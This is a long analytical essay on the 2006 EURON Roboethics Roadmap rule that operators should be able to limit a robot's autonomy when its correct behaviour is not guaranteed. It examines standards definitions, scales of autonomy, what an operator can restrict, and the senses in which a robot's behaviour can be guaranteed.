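# Limiting robot autonomy when behaviour cannot be guaranteed: operator control in non-binding and professional standards

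## Where the rule comes from and what non-binding standards are

A robot's autonomy is its capacity to carry out its task based on its own state and what it senses, without human intervention. In 2006 a network of European robotics researchers recommended that operators should be "able to limit robots autonomy when the correct robot behaviour is not ...". The recommendation had no legal force. It is an example of what lawyers call soft law, which means rules that state expectations of conduct but that a government cannot directly enforce.

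The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) states the rule in a short entry on safety at the end of its chapter on humanoid robots. Gianmarco Veruggio is an Italian roboticist who coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project on the ethics of robotics, coordinated by Veruggio's school in Genoa, Scuola di Robotica. The participants met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting document. Release 1.1, dated July 2006, went out for "restricted circulation" with a request for comments. That same year Veruggio presented the humanoids chapter at a conference of the IEEE, the international association of engineers. The conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, repeats the rule unchanged except for some apostrophes. Later writers tend to give the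 Roadmap a later date. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), the report of a 2023 seminar that took up the same effort, dates it to January 2007, presumably referring to a later release.

The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the ethics of technology, their interest in applied ethics and their openness to other cultures. The rule therefore reflects the views of roboticists who already cared about such questions, rather than those of the profession as a whole. The Roadmap cites the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who found three attitudes among roboticists, one of which was that their work is strictly technical and carries no social or moral responsibility. Roboticists with that attitude are unlikely to have joined the week of discussions in Genoa.

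The contributors wrote about the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and set aside whether a robot could have an ethics of its own. Veruggio and Operto (2006) took the same position that December in their journal article *Roboethics*, and in a later interview Veruggio ruled out any "ethical chip" in the hardware. The rule therefore gives designers something to build and operators something to use. It is not a proposal for a robot that works out for itself when to defer to a person.

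The document was a preliminary list of sensitive problems, looking about ten years ahead. Veruggio stated that it could not be a declaration of principles because the Genoa group was not an institutional committee entitled to issue one. When South Korea's government was reported to be drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio said in *Model behaviour* that he expected slow progress, because a charter should contain answers and the field was still working out the real questions.

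### A request to standards committees

In context, the quoted rule is further from an established rule than it appears on its own. The contributors asked for working groups inside standards committees to study whether international "technical/legal rules" for commercial robots could be defined, with safety as one of five subjects. Someone would have to set up a group, the group would have to find such rules feasible, and a committee would then have to write the text that engineers would work from. The phrase "technical/legal" doesn't specify what kind of text that would be.

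The entry on safety has two sentences. The first calls for systems to control the autonomy of robots, and the second is the rule about operators. The other four entries are more concrete:

- Security: hardware and software keys against inappropriate or illegal use.
- Traceability: a recorder like an aircraft's black box, to document what the robot did.
- Identifiability: serial and identification numbers, as on cars.
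- Privacy: encryption and passwords for sensitive data that the robot needs or collects.

Two of these bear directly on the operator's power. A recorder lets people find out afterwards whether the robot misbehaved and whether anyone restricted it in time. The security keys guard against ill-intentioned people gaining control of a robot's autonomy and altering its behaviour, which the Roadmap lists among its problems. The rule itself makes this danger worse, because an intruder can try to use any channel through which an operator can change what a robot may do.

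The same list of recommendations ends with the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration, a Japanese statement from February 2004. It sets out the expectation that robots will coexist with people as partners, assist them physically and psychologically, and help bring about a safe and peaceful society.

### Why the contributors wanted it

The argument for the rule appears earlier in the humanoids chapter and is based on the robot's need to learn. A humanoid that works among people has to learn the features of its surroundings and tell living beings from objects. It also has to learn about its own behaviour, partly by trial and error, and evaluate its actions. These abilities give it a certain degree of autonomy, so Veruggio concludes that it can sometimes behave in ways its designers cannot predict. A wrong action can then endanger people or the environment.

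Besides unpredictability, the chapter lists the reliability of the robot's internal evaluation systems as a problem. It does not develop the point, but this is a reason to give a human the power to restrict the robot. If a robot's evaluation of its own actions is unreliable, that evaluation cannot be the only trigger for a restriction. Something outside it must be able to intervene, and the rule gives that role to a person.

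The argument has gaps. A machine with a fixed program that steers by its sensors has some autonomy without learning anything. Unpredictability also has sources other than learning. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) mention the uncertainty of the processes that link a robot's sensing to its movement, and software bugs, which no program is free of. If those count, there is good reason for the rule to cover robots that never learn. And surprising behaviour need not be dangerous. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's route across a carpet may surprise its designer and harm nobody.

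That last difficulty may explain why Veruggio later worded the rule differently. In the 2010 interview he predicts that people may have to limit the autonomy of robots "up to a certain extent", especially where robots could harm human beings. The trigger is now possible harm rather than the lack of a guarantee, as it was in 2006, and he no longer mentions the operator. The two wordings cover different cases. A robot whose behaviour cannot be guaranteed but which cannot hurt anyone falls under the 2006 wording and hardly under the 2010 one. The reverse is true of a surgical robot with an excellent record, because it could still do harm.

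The interview also suggests how much human control Veruggio had in mind. Drawing on Ethicbots, a European project on the ethics of robotics, he recommends that people rank above robots in the control hierarchy, as far as cost-benefit and risk analyses allow, but he rejects the idea that a person must approve every robot action in advance. This fits the 2006 wording, in which operators "should be able to" limit the robot. They need the means to limit it but are not committed to using them constantly.

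The whole Roadmap is based on the precautionary principle, which Veruggio takes from the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under this principle, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. The Roadmap adds a caveat from the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini that "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology". The operator-control rule is compatible with both the principle and the caveat, since an unproven robot can still be sold or tested, but someone should be able to limit its autonomy. This link to precaution is an inference, because the Roadmap's list of rules derived from the principle includes informed consent and data protection but not operator control.

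The Roadmap's chapters on industrial, health-care and military robots do not include the rule that operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy. The industrial chapter lists lost jobs and technical dependability as the problems, and recommends retraining and education. The health-care chapter, which covers surgical robots, warns that a breakdown can be fatal, but recommends a joint committee with bioethicists and "high security and reliability". The military chapter lists unpredictable behaviour resulting from machine learning among its problems. The same problem motivates the rule for humanoids, but here the remedies are public debate, critical thinking among the researchers and working groups on compliance with international regulations.

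The contributors probably put the rule where they were already discussing autonomy and did not repeat it, although the silence could also be read as deliberate. They held that humanoids combine almost all the characteristics of other robots and so raise nearly all the same problems, and they addressed their request to "commercial robots" in general. On that reading, the rule also covers factory and hospital robots. It is doubtful that it covers weapons, since a military robot is not a commercial robot in any ordinary sense.

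### Robot and operator

The Roadmap offers no single definition of a robot but sets out four views that people hold, from "nothing but machines" to a new species that will surpass humanity. The best source for a working definition is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) explains that this excludes chatbots and voice assistants, because they are only software, and 3D printers, because they follow their instructions without any coupling to their surroundings.

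Some autonomy, then, is part of what makes a machine a robot. ISO uses the term "robotic device" for machines that use robotic technology but lack some characteristic of a robot, such as a manipulator that a person steers remotely. An operator who removed all of a robot's autonomy would have something close to such a manipulator.

The definition of the operator is more of a problem. ISO's 2021 definition is the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's intended operation. Limiting autonomy, as the rule requires, can also mean lowering the robot's speed or withdrawing one of its functions while the rest continue, and the definition gives the operator no authority to do either. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), closes much of this gap by allowing the operator to change the robot's parameters and programs as well. ISO intends the draft to replace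 the 2021 text, and voting on it closed on 1 May 2026. For the rule, an operator has to be someone with authority to start, supervise, restrict or stop a robot in use, whether beside it or remotely.

### Recommendations, codes, standards and laws

The rule is a recommendation to people who write standards, so its force depends on how far each kind of text can bind people. The Roadmap covers this in a chapter taken from Kathinka Evers's work for the European Commission. The chapter lists ten kinds of instrument, including oaths, appeals, charters and laws. A recommendation is one of the weaker kinds, since it is advice that is neither legally nor morally binding, although it may be strongly urged. A law is a set of principles that a government establishes and courts enforce. The names of the instruments in between do not always show how binding they are. A declaration may or may not be binding,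 depending on who has accepted it, and a convention between states binds those that ratify it.

A professional code is a written set of rules or principles for the conduct of people in an occupation. It binds people through membership. Evers's list includes a comparable statement on laboratory primates by a European federation of laboratory-animal associations, which binds the federation's members morally but has no legislation behind it. Engineering codes also govern people's conduct. They require engineers to put public safety first but do not specify what a particular robot must be able to do.

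Technical standards are missing from the list, which is strange in a document that addresses its main request to standards committees. They come in two forms that are easy to confuse because the same bodies publish both. A guidance standard, such as BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, gives advice. A requirements standard sets conditions that a product or process must meet before anyone can claim conformity with it. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice, and the 2006 rule uses "should".

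Both forms are voluntary in themselves, but a requirements standard gives an assessor something to check. ISO defines verification as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that the requirements have been fulfilled. In a certificate, an assessor attests that a particular product, person or organisation has fulfilled them. No assessor could certify a robot against the EURON sentence as it stands, because it does not state how quickly the limit must take effect or what would count as a guarantee.

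A voluntary text can also gain legal weight without a change of wording. On the cover of an earlier draft, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2020), ISO tells reviewers that drafts may have to be judged as possible standards for national regulations to cite. Once a regulation cites a standard, following it may be the easiest way for a manufacturer to meet a binding duty, and the European Union's rules on machinery and AI make this more than a theoretical possibility. A request from a workshop in Genoa could come to influence how a machine is built in this way, but only if the rule is precise enough for a committee to turn into requirements.

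The Roadmap defines none of the four terms that would need that precision. Autonomy could mean freedom from human input or the range of things a robot may decide, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. A guarantee needs someone to give it, a standard of evidence and a set of conditions under which it holds. The operator might be a trained technician at a console or the elderly patient whom a home robot assists. Limiting a robot could mean slowing it, confining it, taking over its controls or cutting its power, which is not always safe.

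## What robot autonomy is and what it means to reduce it

The ISO robot vocabulary defines autonomy as doing a task without human intervention, and the 2025 draft keeps this definition. A note adds that autonomy comes in degrees, which people can evaluate for a particular application by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from humans. A robot can rate high on one and low on the other, such as a delivery robot that never needs help but often picks a blocked route. The note gives no rule for combining the two into one degree.

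"Autonomy" has a much stronger meaning in AI standards than in the robot vocabulary. In the AI vocabulary that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight (ISO/IEC, 2022). A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". A later specification on the controllability of AI systems places "heteronomous" systems, which take their direction from outside, on a range from direct external control to none (ISO/IEC, 2024). A hospital robot that carries linen all night without help has considerable autonomy in the robot vocabulary but none in the AI vocabulary, because it cannot give itself a different job.

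If the 2006 rule used the AI definition, it would apply to hardly any robot on the market. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, also criticises that definition for contradicting several others in which people set the goal beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, defines an unmanned system's autonomy as its own ability to achieve goals assigned by its human operators or another system.

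The European Union's machinery regulation has a different problem. It counts mobile machinery as autonomous if the machinery has a mode that ensures all the essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt points out that such a machine would stop being autonomous once an essential safety function was no longer guaranteed, when one would expect it only to stop being safe. Under that definition the rule would defeat itself, because the robot would lose its autonomy just when the operator was supposed to limit it. ISO's definition of a robot avoids both problems.

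### Automation, learning and unpredictability

A robot can have any one of learning, autonomy, unpredictable behaviour and automation without the other three. Veruggio's argument for the rule can make the first three look like a single property because it linked learning to autonomy and autonomy to unpredictable behaviour.

Automation means that a machine does work that people used to do. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives an example of automation without autonomy: a factory arm that assembles parts by a fixed sequence of motions, without sensing anything. In *Introduction to AI Robotics* (2019), the roboticist Robin Murphy associates automation with a closed world, where designers can specify everything relevant beforehand and concentrate on stable control loops, and autonomy with an open world, where the robot's models are only partly correct and it has to sense its surroundings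 and adapt.

Fire alarms and airbags also act without human control, so bidt adds the condition that the task must be too complex for anyone to program the system's response to every situation in advance. As a result, even the developers cannot always predict its behaviour. This condition makes unpredictability part of autonomy, so the rule's phrase "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed" would exclude very little. ISO's definition does not require unpredictability. A cart that follows a wall at walking pace and halts at every obstacle has some autonomy under that definition, although anyone who watches it for a few minutes can predict what it will do next.

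Unpredictability without autonomy is common in medicine. Pore, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* that when a doctor pushes a flexible instrument through a blood vessel by hand, the tip may not move at all, or may move much further than expected. Friction, slack and the soft vessel wall cause this. A robot arm following a fully programmed path can also move unexpectedly. The velocity of its hand equals a matrix, the Jacobian, multiplied by the speeds of its joints. Near positions where that matrix loses rank, a modest hand speed can require very high joint speeds, which ISO warns in its draft an operator may not expect.

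ISO/IEC define continuous learning as training that goes on while the system is in operation. A robot that runs on fixed software after delivery does not learn continuously, even if it owes all its skill to earlier training. A system can also learn without being autonomous. For example, the software of a remotely steered surgical arm could learn to filter out a particular surgeon's tremor while the surgeon made every decision.

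Some scales merge these properties. The six levels of autonomy in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) run from deterministic systems, through indeterministic and adaptable ones, up to systems that modify or replicate themselves. A machine whose program includes a random choice ranks above one whose program doesn't, even if both need a person for the same steps.

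### Scales of autonomy

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from undersea work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways in which a person and a computer could share the remote control of underwater equipment. In the later version by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) reproduces, the levels are roughly as follows:

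1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts and informs the human only when its own program selects this.
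10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

The largest change for an operator is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the machine goes ahead at level 6. Moving from level 7 to level 9 changes only what the operator finds out.

The best-known scale is for cars and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE is an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. J3016 lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term and uses "driving automation" instead. The table follows J3016 and the plain-language summary in *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

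| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps momentarily, if at all | Drives | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Drives | Takes over on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Drives, and copes if something fails | Rides | Limited conditions |
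| 5 | Drives, and copes if something fails | Rides | All roads and conditions |

The last column depends on the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. SAE's definition includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A system that leaves its domain may fall back to simpler or safer behaviour. The level does not indicate the domain's size. A shuttle that drives itself around one car park can be at Level 4, while a car that steers and brakes on most roads under supervision is at Level 2. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) wrongly describes Level 4 as driving under all conditions, which only Level 5 does.

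SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change level several times on a journey. The level describes the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver.

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for medical robots in 2017. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's commands. At level 1 it guides or steadies the instrument while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 it performs a particular task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 it works out strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it performs a whole operation without a doctor.

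ISO's note on degrees of autonomy refers to a different method for medical equipment, in the IEC's technical report 60601-4-1. The method is to divide the work into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it) and consider whether a human or the machine performs each one.

### What a single level leaves out

The IEC's division into functions responds to a long-standing objection that a single number doesn't show which function a machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made this point in 2000, when they proposed separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Suppose one bomb-disposal robot maps a building unaided while a person chooses each of its movements, and another needs a person to identify objects but plans and performs the grasp alone. Both robots would be rated at a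 middling level, but an operator who wanted to restrict them would have to intervene at different points.

SAE leaves automatic emergency braking out of its driving automation scale because the braking lasts only a moment, so a Level 0 car can brake hard on its own. Pore and colleagues found that general surgical levels were hard to apply to a subtask such as steering an instrument through a vessel, so they built levels from the subtask's component functions: locating the target, planning the motion and executing it. Scales may also measure different things. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), scales for AI agents can rank the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role towards the user or the user's role towards the agent.

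Defenders of scales reply that people need them to allocate duties. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, recommend universal standards for autonomy levels in healthcare robots, to make legal responsibility more certain when people and robots work together. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) says the car scale gave engineers a common terminology and later expanded to recognise the human roles. New scales are still appearing, such as ISO's (2025) scale for earth-moving machinery.

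The defenders are right that the levels clarify duties. A driver must supervise constantly at Level 2 but not at Level 3, and that distinction is useful even if the number doesn't indicate the size of the domain. An operator who has to restrict a robot, however, needs to know which of its freedoms is causing the trouble.

### More autonomy with no less oversight

On most scales of autonomy, the human has less to do as the level rises, but whether this also means less oversight depends on how autonomy is defined. Under ISO/IEC's definition it does, because that definition excludes oversight. ISO's definition for robots excludes only intervention in the task, so a robot can still count as autonomous when someone watches it all day and could stop it but never does.

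*Beyond Levels of Automation* separates people who are "in the loop", who control the system directly, from those "on the loop", who supervise it.

A robot can perform its whole task alone under on-the-loop supervision as *Beyond Levels of Automation* describes it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* accordingly grades supervision separately from autonomous capability, and ISO/IEC note in their controllability specification that external control can apply at various levels of automation.

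It can also be argued that oversight should increase with autonomy, because a machine that does more by itself can do more harm before anyone notices. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which concerns software agents, calls for more rigorous governance controls at higher levels of autonomy. People can stay involved even when autonomy is high, as they do with driverless cars. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, and AVSC (2026) describes their work as an important operational function. This example only partly supports the argument, since an assistant who helps a vehicle may lack the authority to restrict it.

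A robot that needs no help can still have a supervisor and a working stop button, but designers can also choose to combine high autonomy with little oversight. At the top level in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, people can decide only whether to use the application and perhaps give it general commands, such as a destination.

### What an operator can restrict

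An operator can restrict at least six things separately:

- Task: which jobs the robot may do. A hospital might let it carry linen but not medicines.
- Place: where it may go. For mobile platforms, ISO's draft mentions special markers on floors and walls, and software limits in the robot's internal map.
- Speed and force: how fast it may move and how hard it may push. The draft defines "reduced speed" as a safety function, with a ceiling of 250 millimetres per second for manipulators.
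- Duration: how long it may work before someone has to check it or renew its permission.
- Authority to decide: which actions it may take without approval.
- Learning during use: whether its behaviour may change with experience. An operator could freeze this and leave everything else as it was.

Limiting a robot's speed or force doesn't reduce its autonomy on ISO's definition, because the robot is no less independent of people. Yet slowing a robot down is among the most useful things an operator can do. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at half the speed a robot of the same mass has a quarter of the energy in a collision, and people have more time to react. The rule makes more sense if "limit robots autonomy" means limiting what the robot may do on its own.

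Two hospital delivery robots might differ only in where they may go and what they may do without approval. The corridor robot works only in the corridor between the pharmacy and one ward, where it chooses its own path and never needs approval. The roaming robot may go anywhere in the building, but it stops at every door until a member of staff lets it through. If it makes ten deliveries a day and passes six doors on each, staff give sixty approvals a day.

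The corridor robot is more autonomous when judged by the number of human interventions, but the roaming robot is more autonomous when judged by the variety of conditions it can handle. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) uses both measures. It bases its levels on user intervention, but also remarks that a system has more autonomy if it works under very diverse conditions. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not settle which robot is more autonomous either, because the roaming robot is at level 5 at a door and at a higher level between doors.

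One robot is clearly less autonomous than another only if it has no more freedom on any dimension and less on at least one. This is a partial ordering, which means that some pairs of robots can't be ranked. The corridor robot has less freedom of place but more authority to decide, so neither robot is clearly less autonomous. A hospital could rank them by weighting each dimension, but the right weights would depend on the danger. For example, place should count most if the robot might carry infection between wards, but approval at doors should if it sometimes fails to detect people behind them.

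Carmakers have sold both advanced Level 2 driving systems and Level 3 systems, which need less supervision from the driver. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 systems worked until recently only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on approved German motorways. Advanced Level 2 systems can be available much more widely because the driver remains responsible throughout. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models.

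Hospital staff told only to "limit the robot's autonomy" would therefore not know what to restrict. If building work has made the roaming robot's map unreliable, they should confine it to areas they have checked. If the corridor robot is slow to detect people stepping out of side rooms, lowering its speed would help, but requiring approval at doors would not. A workable rule has to specify which dimension of autonomy to limit, for example by requiring that operators can confine the robot to a chosen area, cap its speed or make certain actions wait for approval.

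Naming the dimension of autonomy to be reduced also helps the operator avoid disabling functions that should stay on. ISO's draft describes a semi-autonomous mode that combines a person's commands with the robot's own program. The person can override the program to steer, and the program can override the person to avoid a collision. An operator who switched such a robot to full manual control to limit its autonomy might also switch off collision avoidance.

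## When a robot's behaviour counts as guaranteed

Hospital staff need to know when to limit a robot's autonomy, as well as how. The 2006 rule applies "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed". Engineers may use "guarantee" to mean a mathematical proof, a bounded failure rate, a completed engineering process or a reasoned safety case, and a robot can have one of these without the others.

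### Four senses of guarantee

A mathematical proof shows that a model of the robot can never break a stated property. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. A safety system runs alongside the robot's ordinary control software. In this system, a software agent monitors whether the robot keeps to its safety properties and takes corrective action if it does not. Engineers verify the agent with formal methods, mathematical techniques that check a program against a specification in every case the model allows. The proof does not cover anything missing from the model, such as a worn wheel or a sensor that misjudges the distance to a wall. The mission also relies on assumptions, including that radiation levels stay stable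 once the robot is at work. If the levels changed, the proof would still be valid but might no longer apply to that room.

A bounded failure rate is a limit on how often a robot fails, for instance fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Testers can count failures without knowing why they happen, so this evidence can include failures whose causes a model omits. But because the rate is an average, an operator can't use it to tell whether the robot will fail at a particular time, and a robot with a very low average may still fail every time the sun shines straight into its camera.

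A completed engineering process guarantees how people built the robot. ISO 13849-1, the basic safety standard for machine controls, requires such a process. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the umbrella association of Germany's accident insurers, designers must now specify each safety function in detail, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction and the permitted response time. They must review that specification before they start designing, and they must plan how to avoid systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the operating procedures will remove it. Many hours of testing may never expose such a mistake, so it makes sense to look for it during development. But a team can complete every step even if it left a hazard out of the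 specification, and the process alone doesn't measure what the finished robot does.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Abeywickrama and colleagues report on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the evidence they expect for autonomous inspection robots. Their expectations included coverage of normal and fallback modes, explicit assumptions about the robot and its environment, tests in simulation and in the real world, and a demonstration that the AI and the safety systems are independent. A safety case can therefore combine proofs, failure rates and process records. It will still omit any hazard that the people preparing it did not think of, and its value depends on how hard reviewers look for such omissions.

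The workshop's list also included guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed. This complicates the 2006 rule, which brings in the operator when there is no guarantee. If the guarantee depends on the operator being able to intervene, the manufacturer cannot remove that ability once the reviewers have accepted the safety case.

### Why the rule needs a threshold

None of these guarantees amounts to certainty. Any motor or chip can fail, so if "guaranteed" meant certain, no robot would qualify. Because operators only "should be able to" limit a robot's autonomy, robots could still work by themselves under that reading. But every robot would need a means of restriction at all times, and the phrase about guarantees would be redundant.

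Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions in control systems, already works with thresholds. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets out the field's main definitions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the current state of the art.

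Someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. British regulators use the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and BS 8611 compares the robot with a human operator doing the same work. Whichever test is used, the rule becomes usable if "guaranteed" means that someone has shown, to a stated standard of evidence and under stated conditions, that the robot's behaviour stays within acceptable limits. Because risk includes severity, the standard of evidence can rise with the harm a robot could do, so a surgical robot would need far more evidence than a robot vacuum cleaner, which would need very little. This reading brings the 2006 wording closer to Veruggio's later concern with possible harm.

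### Uncertain states and the burden of proof

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of AI systems, defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Any other state is unsafe, and a note adds that this includes uncertain states. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down.

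Under these definitions, a robot's state counts as unsafe if nobody can tell whether it is safe. The people who want the robot to carry on therefore have to justify it, and the operator can restrict the robot without proving that something is wrong. ISO/IEC also separate safety from whether the system is operating as specified, so a robot may be doing exactly what its designers specified and still be in an unsafe state.

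Treating uncertainty as enough to make a robot's state unsafe seems too strict for a robot that is uncertain most of the time. The corridor robot that carries supplies between a pharmacy and a ward cannot see through the doors of the side rooms, so it is almost always uncertain whether someone is about to step out. Under this rule it would be unsafe all day, and staff would never let it move.

The definition works better if it refers to uncertainty about consequences. Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres before it brakes and another 0.5 metres while braking, because braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If people can step out of a doorway half a metre in front of it, nobody can guarantee that it will stop in time. At half the speed it needs only 0.1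 plus 0.125 metres, so it can stop before reaching them even though it has no more information about who is behind the door.

The speed limit makes an uncertain state safe, at least for this kind of collision. Those who want autonomy still bear the burden of proof, and they can meet it by limiting what the robot can do. They also have to decide which consequences count, since "unwanted consequences" covers more than injury. If a robot carries an urgent medicine too slowly, the delay is also an unwanted consequence.

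### How many hours without a failure

Suppose that a hospital wants to show from experience that a robot's dangerous failures are rare enough. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

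After 1,000 hours without a failure, the hospital can rule out only failure rates above about three per thousand hours. To show a rate below one per million hours, it would need about 3 million failure-free hours. That would take a single robot 342 years of running day and night, or a thousand robots 125 days. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

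ISO 13849 also uses one dangerous failure per million hours as a boundary. It grades safety functions by their average frequency of dangerous failure, from performance level a (the lowest) to e. The table takes its bands from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and adds how long a safety function would have to run without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the top of each band.

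| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | One robot | A thousand robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 42 days |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |

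To show that a machine reaches these levels, manufacturers calculate how often dangerous failures will occur from data on how long components last, how the circuit is built and what share of dangerous faults the system detects. The most demanding category of circuit must detect 99% of dangerous faults. DGUV explains that even in this category, designers may disregard a build-up of undetected faults that are conceivable but very improbable, provided they document and verify their reasoning.

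A performance level also applies only to a safety function, not to everything the robot does. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that all the safety features of its fenceless robot arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, are certified to level d. The company lists 47 safety functions, and the arm adjusts its speed when it detects objects nearby. Level d is good evidence that such functions will work when needed, but not that the arm will pick up the right part.

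The 3/n calculation assumes that the software, the kind of surroundings and the state of wear stay the same throughout. A million hours in hospital corridors are weak evidence of how safe a robot will be on a building site. Software updates cause the most trouble. If every update restarts the count, a fleet of a thousand robots updated every 30 days never collects more than 720,000 hours on one version. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound would be about four per million hours, which meets only level b.

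Most of the old evidence may still be valid after a small update, but a manufacturer who claims this needs to support it with an argument about what the update changed. That is hard to do for software that has learned its behaviour from data.

### Why learned controllers are hard to guarantee

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a behaviour to particular lines of code and from there to a requirement. In machine learning, as TR 5469 explains, the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) take the place of a specification. An engineer therefore has no individual requirements to check each behaviour against. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody could write those requirements. For instance, no one can list every arrangement of objects a kitchen robot might find in a drawer.

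Engineers normally give each risk its own countermeasure and test each countermeasure separately, but they can't do this with a trained model. If a robot keeps driving into glass doors and engineers add pictures of glass doors to its training data, the new pictures may also change how it responds to mirrors or windows. Ordinary testing methods rely on the structure of the program roughly matching the structure of the problem, and in most learned models it doesn't.

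Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. ISO/IEC use the term "data drift" when the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training inputs, perhaps because the seasons have changed or a technician has fitted a slightly different sensor. In "concept drift", the right answer changes. Their example is a model that judges how far away a person must be for a machine to run safely. If someone later increases the machine's speed, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, even though the sensor readings are the same.

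ISO/IEC point out that AI models are often deterministic and that their outputs only seem probabilistic. A trained network with fixed parameters can give the same output for the same input every time. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint is therefore not quite right to contrast "deterministic" traditional industrial robots with "probabilistic" AI-driven humanoids. But a robot in a busy kitchen hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice, and nobody can test all the inputs it might receive. If a robot goes on learning after delivery, its behaviour also gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

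TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into classes according to what engineers can show about it:

- Class I: they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters engineers have set by hand is an example.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
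- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

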